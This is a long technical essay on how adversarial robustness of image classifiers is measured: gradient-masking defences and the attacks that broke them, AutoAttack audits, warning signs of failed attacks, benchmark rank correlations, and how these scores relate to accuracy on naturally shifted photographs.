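Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a value of 0.66 into 1111110000. It was meant to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. A small change to the value usually leaves the code unchanged and occasionally flips an entry. The derivative is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD can't use it to choose a direction.

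Buckman and colleagues knew this and built a special multi-step attack for encoded pictures. They also used it for adversarial training, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. In their own results, pictures made to fool a separate, adversarially trained network without the encoding reduced accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access could use those pictures too, so the true accuracy under attack was at most 67%.

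Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they classified a picture, but for the gradient they replaced each step with a ramp:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

Rounding the ramp up to a whole number gives back the original code. (The formula printed in the paper rounds down, which would give all zeros.) The ramp has a slope of 1 wherever the pixel value exceeds the threshold, which is crude but gives the attack a direction to follow. Accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reached about 50%, so the encoding had raised the apparent robustness by 30 points while lowering the measured robustness by 20. According to the audit, the network had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that one.

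### An audit with a mistake of its own

Another of the nine defences came from *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018). It randomly switched off some of a trained network's internal values, mostly small ones, and scaled up the rest. Dhillon and colleagues tested it mainly with FGSM, using gradients averaged over random draws. The auditors criticised them for testing only with a single-step attack, which is slightly unfair because the paper also plots results for an iterative attack. The auditors also reported that a multi-step attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

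That result came from a faulty copy of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that the original method averages the network's output over many random passes, but the audit's version did not. To keep clean accuracy near 83% without averaging, that version drew twice as many values per layer as the method prescribes. More values therefore survived pruning, which weakened the defence.

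The audit's attack failed against the correct version of the defence, forcing a chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the pictures even with more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then tried pictures made to fool the undefended network, and those succeeded 70% of the time. An attack that ignores the defence should not normally beat one that takes it into account, unless the defence's gradients are misleading. So they kept the random pruning when classifying pictures but took gradients from the undefended network, and accuracy fell to 0.1%.

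The verdict on the defence still stands, although the original evidence for it was wrong. The episode also shows that a low score needs checking if the auditors rebuilt the defence themselves. Dhillon and Carlini say they could find the error only because both teams had published their code.

### What AutoAttack changed

The 2018 audit used attacks designed for each defence. Croce and Hein instead ran one fixed attack, AutoAttack, on models from 35 papers. For 48 of 49 deterministic models, it gave lower accuracy than the original paper. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack gave an accuracy 0.03 percentage points higher than the original evaluation, which had used a 200-step PGD attack from 180 starting points. AutoAttack also lowered the scores of all nine randomised configurations, seven of them by more than 10 percentage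 points.

Errors of this size change which defence looks best. Among the CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255, the highest reported accuracies under attack were 68.7%, for a network by Zhang and Xu, and 66.9%, for one by Wang and Zhang. AutoAttack reduced them to 36.5% and 26.9%, well below the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' older network. A network by Carmon and colleagues, which had been third with 62.5%, fell only to 59.5% and moved to first place.

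Some attacks failed because of the scale of a network's output scores, not because of a clever defence. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network so confident in its answers that the usual cross-entropy loss had a gradient of zero for almost every pixel value. Their version of PGD with this loss reduced accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while the same method with a loss that ignores scale reduced it to 41.2%. Dividing the output scores by a constant also made ordinary PGD far more effective, although it did not change the classifier's decisions. The network's designers had reported 43.2% accuracy under attack, so they had not been misled.

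### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should not occur if an attack is working properly:

- A one-step attack does more damage than a multi-step one. The single step ends at a permitted picture, and a good search with more steps should find one at least as harmful. If it doesn't, the search has probably become stuck.
- Accuracy stays above zero with unlimited ε. The attacker may then replace a frog with a photograph of a ship that the network correctly calls "ship". True adversarial accuracy is zero for any classifier that gives more than one answer, so every remaining point measures a failure of the attack.
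- Accuracy stays flat or rises as ε grows. Every change allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one.
- An attack that uses no gradients from the defended network does better than one that does. The second attacker has all the information of the first and more.
- Random sampling finds mistakes that a gradient attack misses. Blind guessing in thousands of dimensions is a poor way to find a nearby mistake, so the gradient should have led there first.

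The second and third signs prove by logic alone that the attack has missed something. The others compare two imperfect searches, so the size of the gap between their results matters. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's audit had a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack. The best gradient attack reduced it to 32.3%, and the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. FAB, which uses gradients, did not fool the network on any image. The whole ensemble of attacks reduced accuracy to 18.5%.

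Square Attack also lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network further than the gradient attacks did, to 88.6% compared with 90.6%. The defence still held up, with 88.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point below the reported 89.6%. A gradient-free attack that beats gradient attacks is therefore a reason to test further, but does not by itself show that a defence is broken.

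The absence of a sign proves even less. After catastrophic overfitting, PGD is much stronger than FGSM, but PGD is normally stronger on a healthy network too. The size of the difference reveals the problem, and someone who ran only FGSM would not see it.

### Accuracy in noise as a cross-check

Ford and colleagues proposed checking a defence's error rate in Gaussian noise, which, unlike the signs above, doesn't require an attack. By their linear formula, doubling the distance to the nearest mistake would cut a 30% error rate in noise to about 15%. If a defence is said to increase that distance but the classifier makes as many errors in noise as before, the claim deserves suspicion.

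Ford and colleagues measured accuracy in Gaussian noise for ImageNet defences that they regarded as already broken, among them JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, random resizing and pixel deflection, which moves some pixels around. None of the defences improved it. The researchers concluded that the designers could have discovered the problem themselves with this test. It needs little compute, since it takes only forward passes on noisy images.

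Ford and colleagues credit the 2018 audit with showing that all these defences fail, but two of them, pixel deflection and representation-guided denoising, are not among the nine defences it examined. Ford and colleagues show that bad defences fail the check, but they could not test whether good ones pass, because they knew of no publicly available ImageNet defence that worked.

Checking whether a defence improves accuracy in noise gives mixed results. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network passes this check because it makes fewer errors in noise than an ordinary network. Their MNIST network fails because it makes more errors than an ordinary one, yet tests with AutoAttack confirmed that it resists small changes. The check works only where real robustness also improves accuracy in noise, and anyone who relied on it would have wrongly rejected the MNIST defence.

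False alarms are more likely when the check covers all corruptions instead of only noise. Ford and colleagues recommend testing defences on ImageNet-C and being very sceptical of any that show no gain under changed conditions. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Rusak and colleagues' study would have failed that test, although it resisted attacks much better than an ordinary ResNet-50. Accuracy in Gaussian noise is a more informative check on an attack score than average accuracy across all corruptions, such as fog and contrast, because theory predicts a link to attack accuracy only for noise.

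A bad defence can also pass the check. Training on noise improves accuracy in noise, so a network that combined noise training with useless gradients would pass even though its attack score was far too high. A failed check is best treated as a reason to attack the defence harder, but a defence that passes still needs that attack.

### Ballot readers with no defence at all

The 2018 audit covered defences that interfered with gradients by design. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found the same problem in ordinary, undefended classifiers. They trained six kinds of model to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, a task with small greyscale images and only two possible answers. None of these models is used in real voting machines.

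One of them, a ResNet-20, correctly labelled over 99.9% of unmodified bubbles. The table shows its accuracy on 1,000 bubbles after it was trained on a set that included ambiguous marks. MIM is a version of PGD with momentum. APGD, from AutoAttack, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, and it was run here with two different losses.

| Attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 255/255 (unlimited) |
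|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.1% | 66.8% | 48.0% |
| PGD | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| MIM | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| APGD, difference of output scores | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correct value in the last column is zero. Accuracy under PGD was 16.6% at every ε, while accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy rose as ε grew. A second ResNet-20, trained only on clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles, kept 100% accuracy under all three multi-step attacks with unlimited ε, but FGSM reduced it to 0%. Together, the results for these two networks show three of the warning signs.

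Mahmood and colleagues traced the problem to rounding. For one filled bubble, the network's output scores were 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "no mark". Converting scores to probabilities means raising e to each score and dividing by the sum. The probability of "no mark" comes out at about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which is below the normal range of 32-bit numbers, and the computer rounded it to zero. The gradient starts from the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones:

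(1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0)

Backpropagation multiplies this by further terms, so the gradient is zero for every pixel. A similar bubble with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 kept a usable gradient. The remedy was to attack the difference between the two raw scores, which avoids the conversion to probabilities. In a separate check, however, the second network's gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles. That should have stopped FGSM as well, so the attacks may have differed in some other setting.

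A wrong attack score could matter when a classifier reads ballots. Mahmood and colleagues describe a race with a two-point margin in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank. If an attacker prints altered bubbles on every ballot and only 10% of them register as votes, the trailing candidate can win by half a point. An accuracy of 90% under attack, which would be excellent on CIFAR-10, would not prevent this.

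At ε = 8/255, the strongest digital attack fooled the first ResNet-20 on every blank bubble, but after printing, scanning and a noise-removal step, the network classified 98.4% of them correctly. A simple linear model was still wrong on all of them at ε = 16/255. Only the physical test could show that the digital score underestimated the ResNet-20's robustness to printed attacks but was accurate for the linear model.

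Some measures of an attack's progress may not reveal a bad score. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The networks had either ordinary training or adversarial training at one of two strengths. The rise in loss and the steadiness of the gradient's direction were similar across adversarially trained networks whose accuracy under attack differed substantially. The number of steps before the first mistake distinguished these networks better.

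A smooth attack run is therefore poor evidence of how robust a network is. Durgule's study was small, though. It tested one compact architecture and measured robustness with another attack run, PGD with three restarts. It included no defence known to hide its gradients, so it does not show whether these curves could reveal one.

### What an FGSM score can support

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack can refute a claim of robustness, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The same asymmetry applies to FGSM scores. If a network scores 14% under FGSM at ε = 8/255, at least 86% of the test pictures have a misclassified version within that limit. No later attack can reverse this, provided the attack was run on the actual network and the labels are still correct for the altered pictures.

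Low accuracy under attack does not predict a network's accuracy on foggy or compressed images, and it does not show which of two weak networks is weaker. It is also a less serious flaw where no attacker can access the input.

A high accuracy under attack shows only that the true robust accuracy is somewhere between zero and that score. The first ballot reader scored 72.1% under FGSM at ε = 4/255, but a better attack reduced its accuracy to zero at the same ε. The gap can be just as wide after catastrophic overfitting, and nobody built the network to deceive an attacker in either case.

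To support a high FGSM score, a paper also needs results from a stronger attack, a run with unlimited ε to confirm that the attack works, and a test on adversarial images made by attacking another network. Together, these results give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than FGSM does. If a paper reports only FGSM, readers cannot use the score to decide which of two defences is more robust.

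## Comparisons across many models: do the scores rise and fall together?

An audit shows whether one network's attack score is right. To find out whether clean, corruption and attack accuracy usually rise together, researchers score many networks on several measures and compare the rankings. They summarise the agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Spearman's correlation ranks the networks on each measure and correlates the ranks. Kendall's compares the networks two at a time:

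τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ (all pairs)

Both ignore the size of the scores. FGSM could overstate every network's robustness by 20 points and still rank the networks perfectly.

### Every design in one search space

In 2023, Jung and colleagues published a dataset covering every distinct design in NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of small networks for research on neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good designs. Each network repeats one small cell with six connections, and each connection has one of five settings, such as a 3 × 3 convolution or no connection at all. That gives 15,625 combinations, but many are equivalent, leaving 6,466 distinct designs. They tested all of these on common corruptions and under FGSM, PGD and two attacks from AutoAttack. Unlike leaderboard entries, these networks were not chosen for their good results.

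Jung and colleagues used ordinary training for all their networks. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) covers the same 6,466 designs after adversarial training and compares its dataset with theirs. The table shows Spearman correlations on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Scores compared | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy and PGD accuracy | 0.322 | 0.985 |
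| FGSM accuracy and PGD accuracy | 0.487 | 0.998 |

With adversarial training, clean, FGSM and PGD accuracy rank the designs almost identically (clean and FGSM accuracy have a correlation of 0.989). With ordinary training, PGD accuracy ranks them very differently from the other two, probably because ordinary networks have almost no PGD accuracy at this ε. If one network gets 10 of 10,000 test pictures right and another gets 30, a difference of only 20 pictures determines their order. FGSM is weaker and leaves more correct answers to rank, so the two attacks' rankings differ most for undefended networks at large ε.

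*An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) gives indirect support for this. Zero-cost proxies are quick measurements used to predict how good a design will be without training it. On Jung and colleagues' dataset, the best of 15 proxies had their highest Kendall correlations with FGSM accuracy. The correlations were lower for PGD and lower still for APGD, so these general measures of design quality predicted the ranking less well as the attacks got harder.

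The two datasets also show that the clean accuracy of an undefended network is the score that best predicts how robust the same design will be after adversarial training. PGD accuracy after adversarial training has a correlation of 0.970 with the undefended network's clean accuracy and 0.937 with its FGSM accuracy, but only 0.382 with its PGD accuracy. Clean accuracy is therefore a much better guide than PGD accuracy for choosing a design to train adversarially. FGSM accuracy also predicts well here, probably because it mostly reflects the general quality of the design.

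These correlations are high partly because the catalogue includes many poor designs that do badly on every measure. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* reports that the clean and robust rankings agree well among the weaker designs but differ among the best ones, which are the ones a designer would choose from. The near-perfect agreement between FGSM and PGD was also measured on networks that were all trained in similar ways. A sample with many networks that had collapsed during single-step training would give a much lower correlation.

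### ARES-Bench: the trade-off within one architecture

The results are less consistent for larger photographs and more varied training. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 ImageNet models in a benchmark called ARES-Bench. The models include convolutional networks, such as ResNet and the newer ConvNeXt, and transformers, such as ViT and Swin, which can directly relate distant parts of a picture. Some models had ordinary training, some had adversarial training at ε = 4/255, and others were pretrained on a larger dataset or on unlabeled pictures.

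Liu and colleagues report corruption results as 1 − mCE, in percent, so AlexNet scores 0 and higher is better. They ran AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 on 1,000 random pictures, a sample size that gives scores near 50% a sampling error of about 1.6 points. The table compares ordinary and adversarial training for eight of the architectures.

| Architecture | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | 1 − mCE, ordinary | 1 − mCE, adversarial | AutoAttack, adversarial |
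|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | 23.3 | 15.3 | 34.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 30.7 | 24.4 | 46.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2% | 76.1% | 50.5 | 36.5 | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 77.1% | 53.2 | 38.8 | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 78.1% | 55.4 | 40.7 | 60.1% |
| Swin-B | 83.4% | 76.8% | 45.6 | 39.3 | 57.3% |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 70.2% | 32.0 | 27.8 | 43.7% |
| ViT-B | 75.8% | 73.4% | 34.3 | 36.6 | 49.7% |

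Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy for every architecture in the table and lowered the corruption score for all but ViT-B. Liu and colleagues conclude that, within a given architecture, adversarial robustness trades off against "natural robustness", which covers corruptions and several other kinds of altered image. They describe ViT as the exception based on an average over ten test sets, but on ImageNet-C alone, adversarial training lowered ViT-S's score by 4.2 points.

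Among the adversarially trained networks, however, the scores rise together. Liu and colleagues trained 12 such networks themselves, and in 64 of the 66 possible pairs, the network with the higher AutoAttack accuracy also has the better corruption score. A better architecture seems to help with both, even though adversarial training improves AutoAttack accuracy and usually harms the corruption score.

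Clean accuracy explains only part of the differences in corruption scores. The ordinary ResNet-50 and ViT-B are almost equal on clean pictures, at 75.9% and 75.8%, but ViT-B's corruption score is 11 points higher. Training first on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million pictures, raised the corruption score of ViT-L, a larger ViT, from 35.4 to 65.3 and its clean accuracy from 75.2% to 85.8%. This extra training made ViT more resistant to attacks but made Swin less resistant.

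FGSM ranked the adversarially trained models fairly well. Liu and colleagues give FGSM and AutoAttack scores for 19 of them, including some from other groups, and the two attacks put 160 of the 171 pairs in the same order. But FGSM accuracy was 3.6 to 12.5 points higher than AutoAttack accuracy, depending on the model, so FGSM can put models with similar scores in the wrong order. A Wide-ResNet-50 was half a point ahead of ViT-S under FGSM (51.8% to 51.3%) but 4.4 points behind under AutoAttack (39.3% to 43.7%).

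Some of the scores also need checking. The transformer XCiT-L scored lower under FGSM (55.7%) than under 100-step PGD (57.1%), which is a warning sign of a failing attack. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 49.6%, so PGD may have become stuck, or one of the figures may be a misprint. For Swin-B, Liu and colleagues report an FGSM accuracy of 63.2% in one table and 73.4% in another without explaining the difference, although the clean, PGD and AutoAttack scores are identical in both.

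The ranking can also change with the attack's size. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 at ε = 4/255 that scored 46.7% under AutoAttack at the same ε, while one that another group trained at ε = 16/255 scored 41.0%. Under attack at 8/255, the other group's model scored higher. Liu and colleagues attribute a disagreement between two earlier benchmarks to such differences in ε. One benchmark had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, and the other had found no advantage. Liu and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy over a range of ε instead of reporting a single point.

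### How the choice of models can reverse a trend

The three ConvNeXt networks in the table above show how a correlation can change sign. Among the adversarially trained versions, the larger network in each pair does better on both the corruption score and AutoAttack accuracy. All three pairs are in the same order, so Kendall's τ between the two measures is 3/3 = +1.

Now add the three ordinary versions. Undefended networks have almost no accuracy under AutoAttack at this ε, so treat all three as 0%. The six networks form 15 pairs:

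- The three pairs of adversarially trained networks are in the same order on both measures.
- The three pairs of ordinary networks are tied at 0% under AutoAttack and count for neither side.
- In each of the nine mixed pairs, the adversarially trained network is better under AutoAttack and worse on corruptions, so the orders are opposite.

The correlation is therefore

τ = (3 − 9) ÷ 15 = −0.4

The trend has reversed, although the scores are the same as before. Testing only the adversarially trained networks would suggest that robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions go together, while testing all six would suggest that they conflict. With only the ordinary networks, there would be no AutoAttack ranking to compare with the other scores.

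The result changes again if ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, each in both versions, replace ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-L. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B now has a better corruption score than either ordinary ResNet, and the adversarially trained ResNet-152 has a better one than the ordinary ResNet-50. Six pairs are in the same order and six in opposite orders, so τ is 0. The effect of training on each architecture hasn't changed, but the networks now differ more in general quality, and that difference cancels out the trade-off in τ.

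A correlation across models cannot show how a change in training will affect one model. A more direct test is to compare the same architecture before and after adversarial training. The correlation is more useful for choosing among finished models, if they resemble those in the sample.

### The RobustBench leaderboards

Leaderboards mix architectures, training methods and amounts of data even more freely. On 5 August 2025, the CIFAR-10-C leaderboard at RobustBench had 23 entries, the newest from papers published in 2022. The table shows eight of these entries. "Extra data" means training pictures from outside CIFAR-10.

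| Place | Network | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ensemble of heavily pruned networks | 96.56% | 92.78% |
| 2 | NoisyMix, which combines augmentation and noise | 96.73% | 92.78% |
| 10 | AugMix with a form of adversarial training | 94.77% | 88.53% |
| 13 | Adversarial training, ℓ2, extra data | 94.74% | 87.68% |
| 16 | Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 90.90% | 84.90% |
| 19 | Adversarial training, ℓ∞, extra data | 91.10% | 81.84% |
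| 22 | Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 85.29% | 76.37% |
| 23 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 73.46% |

Clean and corruption accuracy mostly agree on this leaderboard. They put 207 of the 253 pairs of networks in the same order and 45 in opposite orders, with one tie. The ordinary network accounts for 12 of the 45 disagreements, since it is 11th on clean accuracy and last on corruption accuracy. The network in tenth place on clean accuracy scores almost the same as the ordinary network there, but its corruption accuracy is 15 points higher.

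The network in 22nd place, which trained against ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255, is 2.9 points better than the ordinary network on corruptions and 9.5 points worse on clean pictures. Adversarial training may not be the only reason, because the 22nd network is also deeper and wider. The networks in 19th and 22nd place come from the same paper and have the same architecture and attack limit, but one trained with extra data. That one is 5.8 points better on clean pictures and 5.5 points better on corrupted ones, so extra data changed corruption accuracy by more than the 2.9 points between the 22nd network and the ordinary one.

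The attack leaderboard ranks networks very differently. In Croce and colleagues' 2021 list of the top entries for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the first two networks had AutoAttack accuracies of 66.58% and 65.88%. The same networks are 18th and 19th on the corruption leaderboard. Most of the networks above them were trained against corruptions or smaller attacks.

Yet Croce and colleagues also found that networks with higher adversarial accuracy tend to have higher accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The two findings are compatible because they come from different sets of networks. The correlation is among networks trained for adversarial robustness, whereas the corruption leaderboard compares two of those networks with methods built for corruptions. Croce and colleagues point out that gains in adversarial accuracy often come with gains in clean accuracy, so their correlation does not show that resistance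 to attacks itself improves accuracy on corrupted pictures. Effective robustness, which adjusts for clean accuracy, would test that better.

The attack leaderboard's rules also affect the sample, because they exclude networks whose gradients are zero, networks that make random choices and networks that run an optimisation loop while classifying. Attack scores have most often been wrong for these kinds of defence. Excluding them makes the ranking more trustworthy, but agreement between two attacks on the leaderboard is weak evidence that they would agree on an unusual new defence.

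AutoAttack can also overestimate an eligible network's accuracy under attack. One network had 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Croce and colleagues reduced that to 7.4% by running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one. They now flag any network for which Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. They also warn that even a reliable, good score does not guarantee safety in real use, where images may be changed in other ways.

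### What robust models give up in clean accuracy

RobustBench lists the clean accuracy of each robust network but not what the same network would have scored with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, added that comparison for 186 models on four of the attack leaderboards. For each model, he subtracted a reference accuracy from the model's clean accuracy:

Δ = clean accuracy of the robust model − clean accuracy of an ordinary model

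The choice of ordinary model changes the result considerably. On ImageNet, the robust models trail the best published classifier by 17.9 points on average, the median published classifier by 9.5 and an ordinary network of the same architecture by 8.5. The last comparison is the most relevant to how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best classifier may also have a better architecture and far more training data.

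| Leaderboard | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean clean accuracy of the ten most robust | Mean gap to same or similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 93.7% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 93.8% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 74.9% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 77.9% | −8.5 points |

On all four leaderboards, the ten most robust models have higher clean accuracy than the average robust model, although robust models as a group have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. The ConvNeXt example has the same pattern, but with corruption accuracy in place of clean accuracy. Progress over time probably contributes to this, because later models benefit from better architectures and training methods. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 60.3% for those published in 2020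 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

The gaps in the last column are approximate. Of the 184 models that Bunzel could match, 94 have no published ordinary score for their exact architecture, so he used the score of a similar architecture. For example, he compared WideResNet-70-16 with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. A larger ordinary network might have scored higher, which would make the gap larger. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks from 17.5 to 14.0 points, but that uses only ten models. The reference scores also come from different papers with different training recipes. Bunzel proposes training ordinary versions of the architectures that have no published score, and testing robust and ordinary models under the same protocol, which would make the gaps more comparable.

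However, the loss of clean accuracy varies. Two of the matched models score about 0.4 points higher than their ordinary reference, and the average loss on CIFAR-10 is smaller for robustness to ℓ2 attacks than to ℓ∞ attacks. Bunzel's comparison includes no corruption scores, so it cannot show whether robust models make up for lower accuracy on clean images with higher accuracy on images with fog or noise. He reports that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the rankings and his averages omit any later progress.

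### A similar correlation in language models

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong link between ordinary performance and robustness in language models. The researchers gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions, with changes such as paraphrases, different examples in the prompt or added random characters. Performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets.

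Their measure of robustness is output consistency, the share of questions for which a model gives equivalent answers all 24 times. The answers need not be correct, so a classifier that calls every picture "frog" would be perfectly consistent. But consistency is stricter than corruption accuracy in one way, because a single different answer out of 24 fails the whole question, while corruption accuracy gives credit for each version the classifier gets right.

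The choice of sample also matters here because the six datasets range from easy film reviews to graduate-level science questions, which makes a strong correlation more likely. On one reading-comprehension dataset, two models whose performance differed by one point had consistencies of 78% and 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not test strong adversarial attacks, so their result gives no reason to expect that high clean accuracy protects an image classifier from FGSM or PGD.

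## Tests on real photographs: do the scores predict accuracy there?

The comparisons so far were between benchmark scores. In use, a classifier sees new photographs from other cameras and places. Researchers call this a natural distribution shift, because the test data change through collecting different real images rather than editing existing ones to add effects such as noise or fog. Clean, corruption and attack accuracy are all easy to measure in advance, so it matters which of them predicts accuracy on such photographs.

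Taori and colleagues tested this with 204 trained ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They list 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness technique such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet provides, which accounts for only 194 of the 204. The edited test pictures covered 38 corruptions, a version of ImageNet repainted in artistic styles, and PGD attacks with small maximum-norm limits of 0.5/255 and 2/255. The unedited pictures came from five collections.

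| Collection | Contents | Fit with clean accuracy (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet's test set | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes, 113 classes shared with ImageNet | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Video frames, 30 broad classes | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust | Video frames, 24 broad classes | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | No single line |

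### Clean accuracy predicts best

The last column shows how much of the variation in the standard models' accuracy on the new pictures is explained by a straight-line fit to their clean accuracy, on the logit scale. For ImageNetV2 the line explains practically all of it, so ranking standard models by clean accuracy puts them in nearly the same order as ranking them by ImageNetV2 accuracy. The fit on YTBB-Robust is looser, probably because its categories match ImageNet's poorly.

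Clean accuracy predicts how models rank on new photographs but overstates their accuracy. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) cites an accuracy drop of 11% to 14% from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 across a wide range of architectures. People are about equally accurate on both sets, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the drop.

ImageNet-A behaves differently because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models with lower clean accuracy than a ResNet-50 therefore score close to chance, which is 0.5% for 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's clean accuracy, each further point brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A large drop on such a set reflects how the pictures were selected more than how hard they will be for the next generation of models.

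Only extra training data moved accurate models noticeably above the line on ImageNetV2, and the gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness ρ, the distance above the line, of 2.1 points. Several models trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached 1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures fell below the line, with a ρ of −0.23. In the best case that Taori and colleagues describe, extra data reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

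### What corruption and PGD scores add

Because clean accuracy predicts so much, the other two scores are useful only if they explain variation that clean accuracy does not. Taori and colleagues therefore compared nonstandard models' effective robustness on the averaged corruptions with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was r = 0.24, which explains about 6% of the variation. Several models were far more accurate on corrupted pictures than their clean accuracy predicted but gained little or nothing on ImageNetV2.

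For attacks, Taori and colleagues used the drop in accuracy under PGD and found almost no correlation (−0.05). They repeated both comparisons on the other natural test sets and reached similar conclusions. Djolonga and colleagues, who tested 40 models on the same shifts at about the same time, broadly agreed.

One reason for caution is that models differ little in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. In Taori and colleagues' plot, it runs from about −1 to +2 points there, compared with −5 to +20 on corruptions. When the range is this narrow, chance accounts for more of the differences between models, so even a useful predictor would have a low correlation with them. The result is good evidence that training for corruptions had brought little benefit on ImageNetV2, but weaker evidence about photographs that differ more from ImageNet.

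An average over 38 corruptions could also hide one that predicts well. Taori and colleagues checked each corruption separately and found none that predicted every natural shift, though some did better than others. Accuracy on brightened or blurred pictures, for example, correlated more strongly with accuracy on new datasets such as ObjectNet. However, models trained on such pictures had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. Accuracy on a corruption can therefore be a fair indicator of which models do well on new datasets, even if the corruption is not useful for training.

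### Adversarially trained models on video

The two video collections contain runs of neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to a person. In the stricter version of the test, a classifier gets credit for a frame only if it is also right on every frame within ten frames on either side. This resembles adversarial accuracy, but the small changes come from ordinary movement rather than an attacker.

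Adversarial training helped here by one measure but not by the other. Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points on YTBB-Robust, relative to models with the same accuracy on single frames. But for ResNet-50 models, relative robustness τ, the change in accuracy compared with the same model before adversarial training, averaged −8.5 points and −0.7 points respectively.

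Both signs can be correct. Suppose an ordinary network is right on 70% of single frames and on 55% when the worst nearby frame counts, while an adversarially trained version is right on 55% and 46.5%. If a standard model with 55% on single frames would typically be right on 39.8% of worst frames, the adversarially trained network has a ρ of +6.7. It is still 8.5 points less accurate on worst frames than the ordinary network, because more of its answers are wrong even though they change less from frame to frame.

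The exception makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, and adversarial training prepares a network for small changes. ImageNetV2 contains entirely different photographs, so there is no obvious reason for adversarial training to help there. EfficientNet-L2, one of the models with extra data, combined high accuracy with a clear gain on video. It was trained with a method called Noisy Student and had a ρ of 2.4 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust.

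### Why the accuracies fall on a line

The straight line also appears on datasets other than ImageNet. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and ran over 100,000 evaluations. They converted each accuracy to its probit, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% much as the logit does. On this scale, CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted accuracy on each of four other collections with the same or compatible classes, with an R² of at least 0.99. On satellite images from later years, where they scored each model on its worst region, R² was 0.98.

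Changing a network's size, training time or amount of CIFAR-10 training data moved it along the line. Even models trained on 1% of the training set stayed on it.

A simple model shows how such lines can arise. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let each picture be a point in d dimensions drawn from a Gaussian with mean μy and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights w of length 1 has accuracy

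acc = Φ( w·μ / σ )

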